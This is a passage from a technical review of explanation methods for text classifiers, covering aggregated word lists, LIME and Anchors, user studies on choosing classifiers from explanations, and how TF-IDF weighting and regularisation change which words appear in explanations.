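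Ebert and colleagues first tried this on film reviews with an artificial cue. Inserting one of three made-up words into a sentence did not change its label, but inserting a particular pair of them determined the label regardless of the sentence's content. The BERT model learned this rule perfectly. Among the test sentences that it assigned to one class, 227 contained such a pair. When the researchers set the number of clusters to three, one cluster consisted of exactly those 227 sentences.

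The method found a real cue in reviews from the film site IMDB. Ebert and colleagues divided 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative into five clusters. The largest held 71% of the reviews, and its top words were "terrible", "horrible" and "boring". A cluster with only 5% of the reviews had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" at the top. These reviews contain ratings such as "4/10", which reveal that the review is negative. In a single list for the whole class, each of these digits would be ranked individually against words like "terrible".

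A search for rating expressions found them in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The cluster contained half of these reviews, and 98% of the reviews in the cluster had a rating. Most of the ratings it missed were in reviews where the gradient method had not given the digits high scores. With Integrated Gradients instead of the gradient size, no cluster picked out the ratings, and only 13% of the reviews in the best one had any. Clustering depends on the local explanations as much as a list does. It also ignores word order and can't reveal a classifier that relies on the length of a text or the position of a word.

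Ebert and colleagues also made an ordinary word list for a BERT model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They averaged each word's score over all toxic training comments, including those without the word, and kept the ten words with the highest averages among those that occurred at least 20 times. Inserting one of these words at a random place in a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for a word from a list of ten chosen for their statistical association with the toxic class. Masking the words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34 for the first list and 0.22 for the second.

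Dividing every word's sum by the same number of comments doesn't change the order, so this method ranks words the same way as the summed rule, which barely beat random deletion in 2019. The five-word limit probably explains much of the difference. In the invented example, "the", with its score of 0.01, would rarely be among a post's top five words, so its sum would fall from 10 to nearly zero. Scaling each row also makes scores from different texts easier to compare. Processing the scores before adding them can evidently matter as much as the choice between adding and averaging.

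More recent work mostly moves away from one list per class. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. It makes a separate list for each dialogue act, which is what the customer is doing in a sentence, such as stating a travel date. Within each act, it uses either the rule of Mor and colleagues or a log-odds ratio, which compares how often a word counts towards "chatbot" and towards "human" and corrects for rare words. In the lists for stating travel needs, "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot and "my wife" to a human.

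Deleting words from these lists changed predictions more than deleting words from one overall list, on both datasets and with both rules. Some of this difference is almost guaranteed, because a list made from sentences about travel dates, for example, will share more words with another sentence about travel dates, and deleting a listed word has an effect only if the text contains it. Still, a cue that matters in one kind of sentence is easier to see when its scores aren't combined with those from other kinds.

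In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) investigated why a network that assigns cancer types to pathology reports makes errors. They added up each word's scores within each report, put the totals for the most important words in a table with a row for each of about 13,000 reports, and reduced the table to a few principal components. Plotting the reports along the first two components, which captured most of the signal, showed groups with recognisable problems, including wrong labels, missing information and words that pointed to two types of cancer at once. A ranked word list for each cancer type would not show that last problem, because each conflicting word is a good sign of its own type.

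In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) greedily select a small set of local explanations, as submodular pick does, but judge the set by how well its simple models reproduce the classifier's outputs on other inputs. On many problems, as few as five explanations were enough. This criterion is stricter than coverage, which scores a set by the important words it includes, whether or not the explanations predict anything.

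Two methods, neither specific to text, replace the ranking. *ProToMEx* (2026) describes each class by several topics, each a combination of feature values that tend to occur together in the classifier's decisions. For a newsgroup classifier, one topic could contain all the header words and another the theological words. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) extends the criterion behind Anchors from one input to all inputs, and looks for a set of features that largely determines the classifier's output across the whole input space. This set is not ranked or divided by class, so it could show that "posting" matters but not which class it favours.

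## Can people pick the better classifier from its explanations?

A person still has to read the explanations and decide which classifier to use, however the explanations are selected or combined. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using the newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity.

### Two newsgroup classifiers

They trained the same kind of support vector machine twice, first on the original posts and then on the posts with many of the words they didn't expect to help elsewhere removed, including headers and names such as "Keith". They then collected 819 web pages on each topic to test both versions outside the newsgroups.

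| Version | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original classifier, even though it did little better than chance on the web pages. The cleaned version still got nearly a third of the pages wrong, so it may also have relied on some spurious cues.

The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each looked at six posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. In Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a podcast interview, Ribeiro says the researchers told the participants about the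 web pages, so the participants knew where the classifier would be used.

Four groups of 100 people took part. Two groups got explanations from LIME, and two got them from a greedy method. The greedy method keeps removing the word that contributes most to the prediction until the prediction changes, then lists the removed words. Within each pair, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts chosen by submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues adapted to alternate between the two classifiers. All four groups were good at finding the better classifier. Submodular pick beat random posts with both methods, and LIME beat the greedy method with both ways of choosing posts. In the interview, Ribeiro puts the success rate at 89%, presumably for LIME with submodular pick. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 94%, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

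The choice of posts mattered, probably because six random posts can easily miss the less common cues. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, so six random posts have a 77% chance ($1-0.78^6$) of including it at least once. According to Ribeiro, "Keith" occurs in 12% of the atheism posts. If the two newsgroups are equally large, that is 6% of all posts, and six random posts would include the name only 31% of the time. For a cue in 1% of posts, the chance falls to 6%. A class word list draws on all the posts, so it could do better on rare cues if the aggregation rule doesn't rank them too low.

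Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Here the decision is which classifier to use, and the natural payoff is accuracy on the web pages. Choosing at random gives 63.2% on average, and always choosing correctly gives 69.0%. Choosing correctly 89% of the time gives

$$0.89\times 69.0+0.11\times 57.3=67.7$$

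The explanations therefore delivered about 4.6 of the 5.9 percentage points that were there to gain.

### How far the newsgroup result carries

The experiment had no group that chose without explanations, but this is probably a minor problem. Ribeiro and colleagues say the two classifiers usually made the same prediction, so people without explanations would have had almost no basis for choosing. The paper also cites an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still didn't notice the classifier's serious problems.

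More importantly, the experiment did not include two equally good classifiers, or a pair in which the better one used the stranger words. Participants always had to choose one of the two, and the right one always used more sensible words because the researchers had made it by deleting the less sensible ones. "We set up models that we know are untrustworthy," Ribeiro says in the interview. He adds that he wouldn't know how to measure whether people trust a model that deserves it, except by seeing whether they use it or pay for it. The experiment can therefore show that people notice obvious cues, but not how often they would reject a sound classifier because of an odd-looking word.

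Two classifiers from ordinary development may also differ less clearly. Both might use header words, but one twice as heavily. A participant would then have to compare the sizes of the scores instead of spotting a word that doesn't belong. The good results with the greedy method suggest that the participants did not need accurate scores, since a few strange words were enough to identify the original classifier.

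Participants in the experiment saw each word in its post, not in a class word list. "Host" appeared in a header line, and "Keith" in a signature or a quotation. This context makes many cues easy to recognise. A class word list covers more posts but leaves out the context.

### Simulated readers

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated the choice, using their pairs of 30-tree random forests trained on product reviews with ten artificial words. The simulated reader sees the explanations of a few reviews and marks every artificial word in them as untrustworthy. It then counts the predictions on the validation data that depend on the marked words, and chooses the classifier with fewer. Over 800 runs, the reader chose correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy method. LIME with submodular pick did best, especially when the reader saw only a few reviews. With a method based on the gradients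 of a smooth approximation to the classifier, the reader did barely better than chance.

This is evidence that the explanations are faithful, at least on small forests, but it assumes that the reader can recognise a spurious word. The simulated reader already knows all ten artificial words. It also counts the affected predictions across the whole validation set, whereas the crowd workers saw only six posts.

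In a related simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labelled a quarter of all words untrustworthy and tested whether a reader could tell which individual predictions depended on them. With LIME, the reader subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy words and rejected the prediction if the remaining scores favoured the other class. This reader scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The greedy method gives no scores, so its reader rejected every prediction whose explanation contained any untrustworthy word, and scored between 45 and 58. The same rule scored about 14 when the explanations were made of random words.

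The last result is close to what one would expect. If a quarter of words are untrustworthy, only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of random ten-word lists contain none of them, so a reader who rejects any list with an untrustworthy word rejects nearly everything. Someone who dismisses a classifier because one word in its top ten looks odd is using the same rule.

### Removing words and noticing snow

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and clicked on the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues removed each person's words from the data and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of these, and another five on each of the resulting fifty, which gave 250 classifiers.

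In the Data Skeptic interview, Ribeiro says that accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 72%. That is higher than the 69% for the version he had cleaned himself. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words. Of these, 174 were chosen by at least half of the people and 68 by all of them. With random posts, people removed an average of 157 words.

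This experiment is better evidence than the first that people can recognise spurious words. The participants didn't know the web pages existed, and accuracy on those pages is an independent measure of whether their choices helped. But accuracy measures only the net effect of those choices. The original classifier relied so heavily on headers and names that removing 160 spurious words along with 40 useful ones might well have improved it. Agreement between participants can't rule this out, because people may share a wrong idea of which words are useful. The experiment also had no group that removed words without seeing explanations.

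The best-known of the 2016 experiments uses images. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with them.

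| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentions snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the students answered the same questions about the same images twice, and some may have thought of the snow because they were looking a second time. They also never saw a sound classifier, so we don't know whether the explanations helped them tell sound classifiers from flawed ones or just made them more suspicious.

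*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later experiment with wolves and huskies that controls for what people already know. Participants studied a classifier's predictions and then had to predict its answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help. Across this series of experiments, people were worse at predicting the classifier's answers with uninformative explanations than with none.

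### Trusting an explanation because it is there

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) found that people respond even to explanations without content. They asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A linear support vector machine on word counts was right 87% of the time, and people without help were right 51% of the time. People's accuracy rose to 62% when they saw the classifier's prediction, and to 73% when they also saw the ten words with the largest coefficients in the review coloured blue.

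Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of reviews for which people gave the same answer as the classifier. Trust was 78.7% when the coloured words showed the classifier's real coefficients and 73.4% when the same number of words were coloured at random. That difference is significant, so people did get something from the real coefficients. But trust with random colouring was also significantly higher than with the prediction alone, so colouring made people more willing to accept a prediction even when it explained nothing.

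The real colouring didn't clearly help people notice mistakes, either. In every group that saw predictions, people agreed with the classifier more often when it was right than when it was wrong. That difference was statistically significant with the random colouring but not with the real one.

When people compare two classifiers side by side, both come with explanations, so any trust people give to explanations as such should largely cancel out. A developer who reads the word list of a single classifier is at greater risk of being falsely reassured.

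Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, and these did not significantly improve the decisions. They also prove that explanations cannot help a perfectly rational person who already has the text and the prediction and knows how they relate to the right answer, because the explanations are computed from what that person already has.

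Choosing between classifiers is a different task, because the reader wants to know how each classifier behaves. LIME runs the classifier on thousands of altered texts, and the reader can't learn the results of those runs from six posts and their predictions. An explanation can therefore give even a perfectly rational reader new information about the classifier. The meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that explanations help, but it isn't strong evidence that they fail at this task.

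### Which explanations people prefer

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared explanations of a whole classifier with explanations of single predictions. The classifier was a linear support vector machine that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. To explain it as a whole, they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to imitate its predictions, and showed people the regression's words or the tree's rules. To explain single predictions, they used LIME and Anchors. Of the 42 people they recruited online, 39 gave a valid answer to the question about trust.

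| Explanation | What it explains | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the logistic regression | Whole classifier | 3.04 | 27 |
| Rules from the decision tree | Whole classifier | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | One prediction and similar texts | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | One prediction | 2.55 | 2 |

The reasons people gave suggest that this result is not good news for word lists. They trusted an explanation because its words were "really related to the movie" or because it sounded like a review. All four explanations were of the same classifier, so these preferences can't show which classifier is better. A person with the same preferences might well trust a list without "Posting" more than a list that correctly includes it. Trust didn't match usefulness either. Cesarini and colleagues also timed people as they classified reviews themselves, and concluded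 that Anchors was the most useful of the four.

Two user studies from 2025 don't settle this question for text classifiers. *CafGa* (2025) showed people three explanations of a language model's output, one made by another participant and two by automatic methods, and asked which was most helpful. It did not ask them to compare models. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to choose between models, but the models classified images. The researchers noted that explanations don't always contain information that helps with the choice, so they picked images for which anyone who understood the explanations could choose correctly. Success in such a test shows that people understand the explanations, but doesn't show that they could usually use them to pick the better model.

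### Words that are hard to judge

The hotel reviews contain a cue that is much harder to judge than "Posting". Lai and Tan gave people training examples, including a fake review with many coloured occurrences of "my". One participant reported using this as a rule and looking for reviews with many occurrences of "my" and "I". Many developers would delete both words without much thought because they are stop words.

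Whether "my" is a spurious cue depends on why it appears in the fake reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and crowd workers were paid to write the fake ones. People who invent a hotel stay may talk about themselves more to sound convincing. In that case "my" reflects a real habit of speech, and a good classifier should use it. Or it may only reflect how crowd workers write when asked for a fake review. The word would then be of little use for detecting fake reviews by a hotel's own staff.

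Either possibility could produce the same word list and coefficients. Deleting "my" from the reviews would change the predictions equally in either case, because the classifier relies on the word in both. Even a reader who knows exactly how the researchers collected the data would need fake reviews from another source to decide between the two possibilities. The same problem arises with the Swedish word for "also" in the parliamentary speeches that Saynova and colleagues studied.

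Ribeiro mentions a similar case in the Data Skeptic interview. The newsgroup classifiers learned that "god" with a small *g* is more common in posts about atheism, which he considers a useful pattern. This spelling is a habit of the writers that could well carry over to web pages. A list that prints every word in lower case would hide the pattern, because "god" would look like an ordinary topic word, and a reader might wonder why it points to atheism.

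Spurious cues can also look sensible. Suppose several frequent posters in the Christianity group have "Trinity College" in their signatures. "Trinity" would then be as spurious as "Keith", but few readers would object to it on a list of words the classifier associates with Christianity.

### Automating the judgement

People can't check thousands of explanations by hand, so Tung and colleagues wrote a program called TOKI that judges whether a prediction rests on words related to its class. It works as follows:

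1. Explain the training texts that the classifier gets right, and average each word's attribution scores for each class.
2. Group the words whose embeddings are similar.
3. Keep a group as keywords if its average embedding is close enough to that of the class name.
4. To judge a new prediction, explain it and find the most similar word from step 1 for each word in the explanation. If that word is a keyword, count the explaining word as related to the class.

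Let $s_i$ be the score of word $w_i$, and let $r(w_i,c)$ be 1 if the word is related to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The prediction passes if

$$\sum_i s_i\,r(w_i,c)\ \ge\ \sum_i s_i\,\bigl(1-r(w_i,c)\bigr)$$

Six embedding models vote on which words are related. For step 3, the program sets the threshold for "close enough" at the value that best separates about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from as many random pairs of words.

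Tung and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human judgements of about 8,000 correct predictions. With LIME explanations, the verdicts matched the human judgements for 88% to 96% of predictions, depending on the set. The results were weaker for predictions that people considered untrustworthy. The last column of this table is derived from the error rates that Tung and colleagues report.

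| Texts | Predictions | Untrustworthy according to people | Share of these that TOKI flags | Share of TOKI's flags that people agree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 47 | 64% | 79% |
| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 739 | 78% | 89% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 304 | 66% | 63% |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 45 | 69% | 28% |
| Samples from six other datasets | 245 | 19 | 74% | 50% |

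On the software reports, a program that passed every prediction as trustworthy would agree with people 98% of the time, more often than TOKI does. Where untrustworthy predictions are rare, most of TOKI's flags are false, and a developer would still have to check them all. TOKI does need its keywords, because a simpler version that compared each word directly with the class name passed only 1% to 40% of the predictions that people considered trustworthy.

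The human judgements are about plausibility. For the film reviews and newsgroup posts, crowd workers saw the highlighted words and guessed the classifier's answer, and a prediction counted as trustworthy if they guessed correctly and confidently. For mental health and hate speech, it counted as trustworthy if at least half of the explanation's words were among those that people had marked as reasons for the label. Nobody changed a word to see whether the prediction depended on it. Agreement with these judgements shows that the program can imitate a human reader, including the reader's mistakes. It would probably rate a prediction as untrustworthy if the explanation highlighted "my" in a fake review, which might be a legitimate cue, and as trustworthy if it highlighted "Trinity" in a signature.

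Tung and colleagues have some evidence that the suspicious words affect predictions. They used the program's word lists to rewrite texts so that the classifier would change its answer. They replaced some words with similar ones that have low scores for the right class, and others with unrelated words that have high scores for a wrong one. On Amazon reviews, this succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 19% for an existing method that chooses replacements by meaning alone. But some of the successes must come from replacing legitimate words with weaker ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spurious cues.

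*UNMASK* (2026) looks for spurious patterns before anyone examines what the classifier uses. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it writes a description, a justification and a short piece of code that checks texts for it. A second language model later edits texts to test whether the patterns affect the classifier. The patterns can involve a text's structure as well as its words, so they could include a block of header lines that a word list would split into separate words. The first model isn't given a word list, so a sensible-looking one can't influence its proposals. It still has to judge what the task requires, and the hotel reviews alone would give it no better grounds than a person has for deciding whether "my" is a sign of lying.

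## How term weighting changes the words that are shown

A word-level explanation lists only the highest-ranked words, so even a reader who would recognise every spurious word can miss those that rank too low to appear. In a linear model, a word's rank depends partly on term weighting, the rule that turns word counts into the classifier's inputs. Two developers who train the same kind of classifier on the same texts can therefore get different lists if they use different term weighting.

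### Counts, presence and rarity

Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs in text $i$. The simplest weighting passes this raw count to the classifier unchanged, so a word that occurs ten times in a post counts ten times as much as a word that occurs once. According to *TF-IDFC-RF* (2020), it is widely accepted that this gives repeated occurrences too much weight. Binary presence goes to the other extreme and ignores repetition:

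$$b_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_{ij}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, multiplies the count by a rarity factor $v_j$. If $N_j$ of the $N$ texts in the collection contain word $j$, the classical formula is

$$m_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N}{N_j}$$

A word that occurs in every text has a factor of zero and drops out. The version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, which is also scikit-learn's default, is

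$$v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

and never falls below 1. In scikit-learn's newsgroup example, which has 2,034 training posts, a word found in five posts gets a factor of 6.8 and a word found in 400 posts gets 2.6.

Most tools then scale each text to unit length:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{m_{ij}v_j}{L_i},\qquad L_i=\sqrt{\sum_k m_{ik}^2v_k^2}$$

This step is meant to factor out the length of the text, as *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019) explains. Otherwise a long post would have larger values than a short one on the same subject. Many other variants exist, but Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025), in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, describe a common template with one factor for the word's weight within the text, one for its weight across the collection, and one for length. The scikit-learn example changes the first factor by replacing the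 count with $1+\log m_{ij}$, so ten occurrences count only 3.3 times as much as one.

Suppose a very short text contains "host" twice and "church" once, and the rarity factor is 2 for "host" and 5 for "church". By the second formula, "host" would then appear in about 37% of texts and "church" in about 2%.

| Weighting | Value of "host" | Value of "church" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 1 |
| Binary presence | 1 | 1 |
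| TF-IDF | 4 | 5 |
| TF-IDF, unit length | 0.62 | 0.78 |

### One classifier, two lists

With TF-IDF values and no scaling to unit length, a linear classifier gives text $i$ the score

$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_jm_{ij})=\sum_j(\lambda_jv_j)\,m_{ij}=\sum_j\theta_jm_{ij}$$

The left side is a TF-IDF model with coefficients $\lambda_j$. The right side is a model on raw counts with coefficients $\theta_j=\lambda_jv_j$. They give every possible text the same score, so they make the same predictions and rely on the same words to the same degree. Their coefficients can still rank the words differently:

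| Word | $v$ | TF-IDF coefficient $\lambda$ | Count coefficient $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| host | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| church | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

"Host" comes first when words are ranked by their TF-IDF coefficients, and "church" comes first when they are ranked by their count coefficients. Both lists are correct, because the first ranks words by the effect of one unit of TF-IDF and the second by the effect of one more occurrence. But a reader who mistook them for lists from two classifiers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first classifier relies more on header words.

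A word's contribution (coefficient times value) is the same in both models, since $\lambda_jv_jm_{ij}$ equals $\theta_jm_{ij}$. In the short text above, "host" contributes 2.4 and "church" 1.5. We can therefore compare contributions across weightings, as long as both scores are in the same units, but we can't compare raw coefficients.

Binary presence is the only weighting under which a word's contribution equals its coefficient in every text that contains it. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) uses a logistic regression with this weighting as a baseline and takes each word's importance directly from its coefficient. Such a model generally cannot be converted into a count model, because it treats one occurrence and ten occurrences alike, so the two models differ on texts that repeat a word.

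### Why rare cues become cheaper to use

So far the weighting has changed only the description of a fixed classifier. It also changes what the classifier learns, because developers usually train linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, in *Text as Data*, note that penalised regressions apply to text more or less exactly as they do elsewhere. With an L2 penalty, training minimises the prediction error plus $\rho\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $\lambda_j=\theta_j/v_j$,

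$$\rho\sum_j\lambda_j^2=\rho\sum_j\frac{\theta_j^2}{v_j^2}$$

With raw counts the penalty would be $\rho\sum_j\theta_j^2$. TF-IDF divides the penalty on the effect of one occurrence of a word by $v_j^2$, so the reduction is largest for the rarest words. In the example, the penalty for "church" is $2.25\rho$ in the count model and $0.09\rho$ in the TF-IDF model, while the penalty for "host" is $1.44\rho$ and $0.36\rho$. TF-IDF therefore changes the penalty for "church" from larger than the penalty for "host" to a quarter of it.

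A simplified case shows what this does to a spurious cue. Suppose that $n$ training posts contain a certain word once each, that no other word helps with those posts, and that the ideal effect of the word on their scores is $r$. With squared error, training minimises $n(r-\theta)^2+\rho\,\theta^2/v^2$, and the solution is

$$\theta=\frac{n}{n+\rho/v^2}\,r$$

For raw counts, $v$ is 1. The table gives the share of the ideal effect that each model learns at $\rho=10$, for a surname and a header word in a collection the size of scikit-learn's.

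| Word | Posts | $v$ | Learned from raw counts | Learned from TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 5 | 6.8 | 33% | 96% |
| Header word | 400 | 2.6 | 98% | 100% |

The header word appears in so many examples that the penalty hardly matters. The surname appears in only five, and switching to TF-IDF nearly triples its effect. The difference between the two lists would reflect a real difference between the models, since the TF-IDF model relies more on the surname and its contributions are larger too.

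How much this matters depends on the penalty. At $\rho=0.1$ the count model would learn 98% of the surname's effect. Scaling to unit length makes all the values smaller, which makes a given $\rho$ much stricter for every word, so a fair comparison would tune $\rho$ separately for each weighting. Real posts can also contain both the surname and the header word. The model then divides the credit for the label between them, and the discount favours the surname. If the two words were equally useful and only the penalty decided between them, each word's share would be proportional to its $v^2$.

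The argument applies to penalised linear models. A decision tree only compares each value with a threshold, so multiplying all of a word's values by the same factor moves the threshold and changes nothing else. Scaling texts to unit length can still change a tree, because it divides each text's values by a different number.

If a poster's name ranks high on the list, switching to raw counts could reduce the classifier's reliance on names, but it would not address common header words and would also penalise rare legitimate words more heavily. The strength of the penalty also affects which words a reader sees. *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (2015), which presents a tool for summarising texts with short lists of phrases, suggests that researchers can choose the tuning parameter according to how far they want to prune rare phrases. A surname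 may be missing from such a list only because of this setting.

### Deleting a word changes the others

When each text has unit length, removing a word also shrinks the denominator $L_i$, so the values of all the other words go up. In the short text with "host" twice and "church" once, the unit-length values are 0.62 and 0.78. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3, the contributions are 0.37 and 0.23, and the score is 0.61. Deleting "church" raises the value of "host" from 0.62 to 1, so the score only falls to 0.60, even though "church" contributed 0.23.

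Conversely, if the coefficient of "church" were zero, deleting the word would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.60. If reliance is defined as a change in predictions, the classifier would then rely on "church" in this text, even though the word's coefficient and contribution would both be zero. The effect is real, but it occurs because "host" becomes the only word left in the text. Deleting any other word with a zero coefficient and the same rarity would have the same effect.

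In longer texts, deleting a single word has little effect on the values of the other words. If the deleted words account for a share $H$ of the squared length, every remaining value grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-H}$. Deleting one word with a share of 1% would raise the other values by 0.5%, while deleting a block of header lines with a share of 30% would raise them by 20%. If the body of the post points to Christianity and the header to atheism, deleting the header removes the evidence for atheism and also amplifies the evidence for Christianity.

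Replacing the word instead of deleting it can avoid this if the replacement is in the vocabulary, is about as rare as the original, and has a coefficient near zero. A placeholder such as "UNK" doesn't help because, as Lopardo and colleagues point out, a TF-IDF model ignores any word outside its vocabulary, so inserting the placeholder has the same effect as deleting the word.

### What LIME reports for a linear model

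LIME deletes many words at once, so the changing denominator affects all its samples. This is the source of the factor of 1.36 in LIME's score for word $j$ in text $i$, which Mardaoui and Garreau derive for a classifier whose output is a linear sum of unit-length TF-IDF values:

$$\hat\beta_{ij}\approx1.36\,\lambda_jx_{ij}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$ has almost no effect on the other words' scores. The factor is larger than 1 because a word that remains after the deletions has a higher value in the shortened texts than in the original.

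The result assumes that LIME draws enough samples for its own penalty to be negligible, gives them nearly equal weight, and scores every word instead of first selecting a few. It also assumes that the text has many distinct words, none of which accounts for much of its length, so the two-word example above doesn't qualify. The value 1.36 is a rough approximation, but it is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Mardaoui and Garreau tested the formula on a text with 29 distinct words at LIME's default settings, which don't weight the samples equally, and the scores still closely matched its predictions.

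The formula applies to explanations of the linear sum. But with logistic regression, people normally use LIME to explain the probability, so posts with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 usually add less to a class word list than less certain posts with the same words.

We can now derive what a class word list built from these scores shows. Adding up the scores over many texts gives the first expression below, and averaging over the $N_j$ texts that contain the word gives the second:

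$$\text{sum}_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_jv_j\sum_i\frac{m_{ij}}{L_i},\qquad \text{average}_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_jv_j\cdot\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i\frac{m_{ij}}{L_i}$$

Both contain $\lambda_jv_j$, the count coefficient $\theta_j$, and neither ranks words by the TF-IDF coefficient $\lambda_j$. A developer who prints a model's TF-IDF coefficients and then runs LIME on the same model should expect two different lists, even if LIME works perfectly.

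If all the texts have the same length $L_i$ and no word occurs twice in a text, the average is proportional to $\theta_j$ and the sum to $\theta_jN_j$. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a rarity factor of 2 for "host" means that 367 texts contain the word, and a factor of 5 for "church" means that 17 do. The averaged list ranks "church" first, with 1.5 against 1.2 for "host", but the summed list ranks "host" first, with about 440 against 26. The rarity factor can't make up for the lower frequency because it grows only logarithmically as a word becomes rarer. In the scikit-learn collection, a surname in five posts would need a coefficient about 30 times as large as that of a header word in 400 posts to rank equally in a summed list.

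The newsgroup lists from scikit-learn rank words by their summed contributions. They multiply each coefficient by the word's average value over all training posts, including those without the word, which gives the same order as summing the exact contributions. "Keith" therefore had to be both common and influential to top the atheism list. The lists for two other groups also have suspicious words in second place, "university" for computer graphics and "com" for a general religion group. Both words probably come from header lines and e-mail addresses, and both leave the top five once the filter removes that material.

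### What Anchors reports for a linear model

For a linear classifier on TF-IDF values, Anchors picks the words with the largest positive $\lambda_jv_j$. Lopardo and colleagues show that Anchors adds every occurrence of the top word before moving to the next, until the prediction holds in at least 95% of the altered texts.

The number of times a word occurs doesn't affect this order, though it does affect LIME's. Each occurrence outside the anchor has an even chance of being kept, so fixing one in place raises the expected score by half of $\lambda_jv_j$, however many other copies there are. Suppose a longer text contains "host" twice and "church" once. LIME would rank "host" higher because its two occurrences total 2.4, compared with 1.5 for "church". Anchors would start with "church" because one occurrence of it counts for 1.5, compared with 1.2 for one occurrence of "host".

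This result also has conditions: the algorithm must examine every possible anchor, the text must be long, the anchor must cover no more than half of it, and the classifier's intercept must not be too negative. Lopardo and colleagues checked the prediction with the ordinary code, on logistic regressions that classified reviews with an accuracy of 85% to 88%. They compared each anchor with the same number of words with the largest $\lambda_jv_j$, and measured the overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one of the sets.

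| Reviews | Average overlap, all positive predictions | Average overlap, probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The theory works well for uncertain predictions. When the classifier is confident, many different sets of words are enough to preserve the prediction, and the code in effect picks one at random. Confident predictions are common, so the words in a class list made from anchors depend a good deal on chance. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern for three neural networks on TF-IDF values, with the gradient in place of the coefficient. Overlaps over all positive predictions ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

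Repetition affects Anchors explanations when the classifier only checks whether words are present. Lopardo and colleagues consider a rule that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". With four copies of "very", the chance that random replacement removes all of them is 1/16, or 6%. This exceeds the 5% that the 95% threshold allows, so "very" has to be in the anchor. With five copies the chance is 3%, and "very" drops out of the explanation although the rule still requires it. A header word repeated in several lines could disappear in the same way.

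*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compared LIME and Anchors with the exact contributions $\lambda_jx_{ij}$ of logistic regressions on the same three kinds of review. LIME recovered the most important words well. The overlap for Anchors was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. Anchors overlapped only slightly more with the order it should follow in theory, so ignoring repetition probably explains little of the mismatch, and the random choice among sufficient sets probably explains more.

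### Large coefficients and common words

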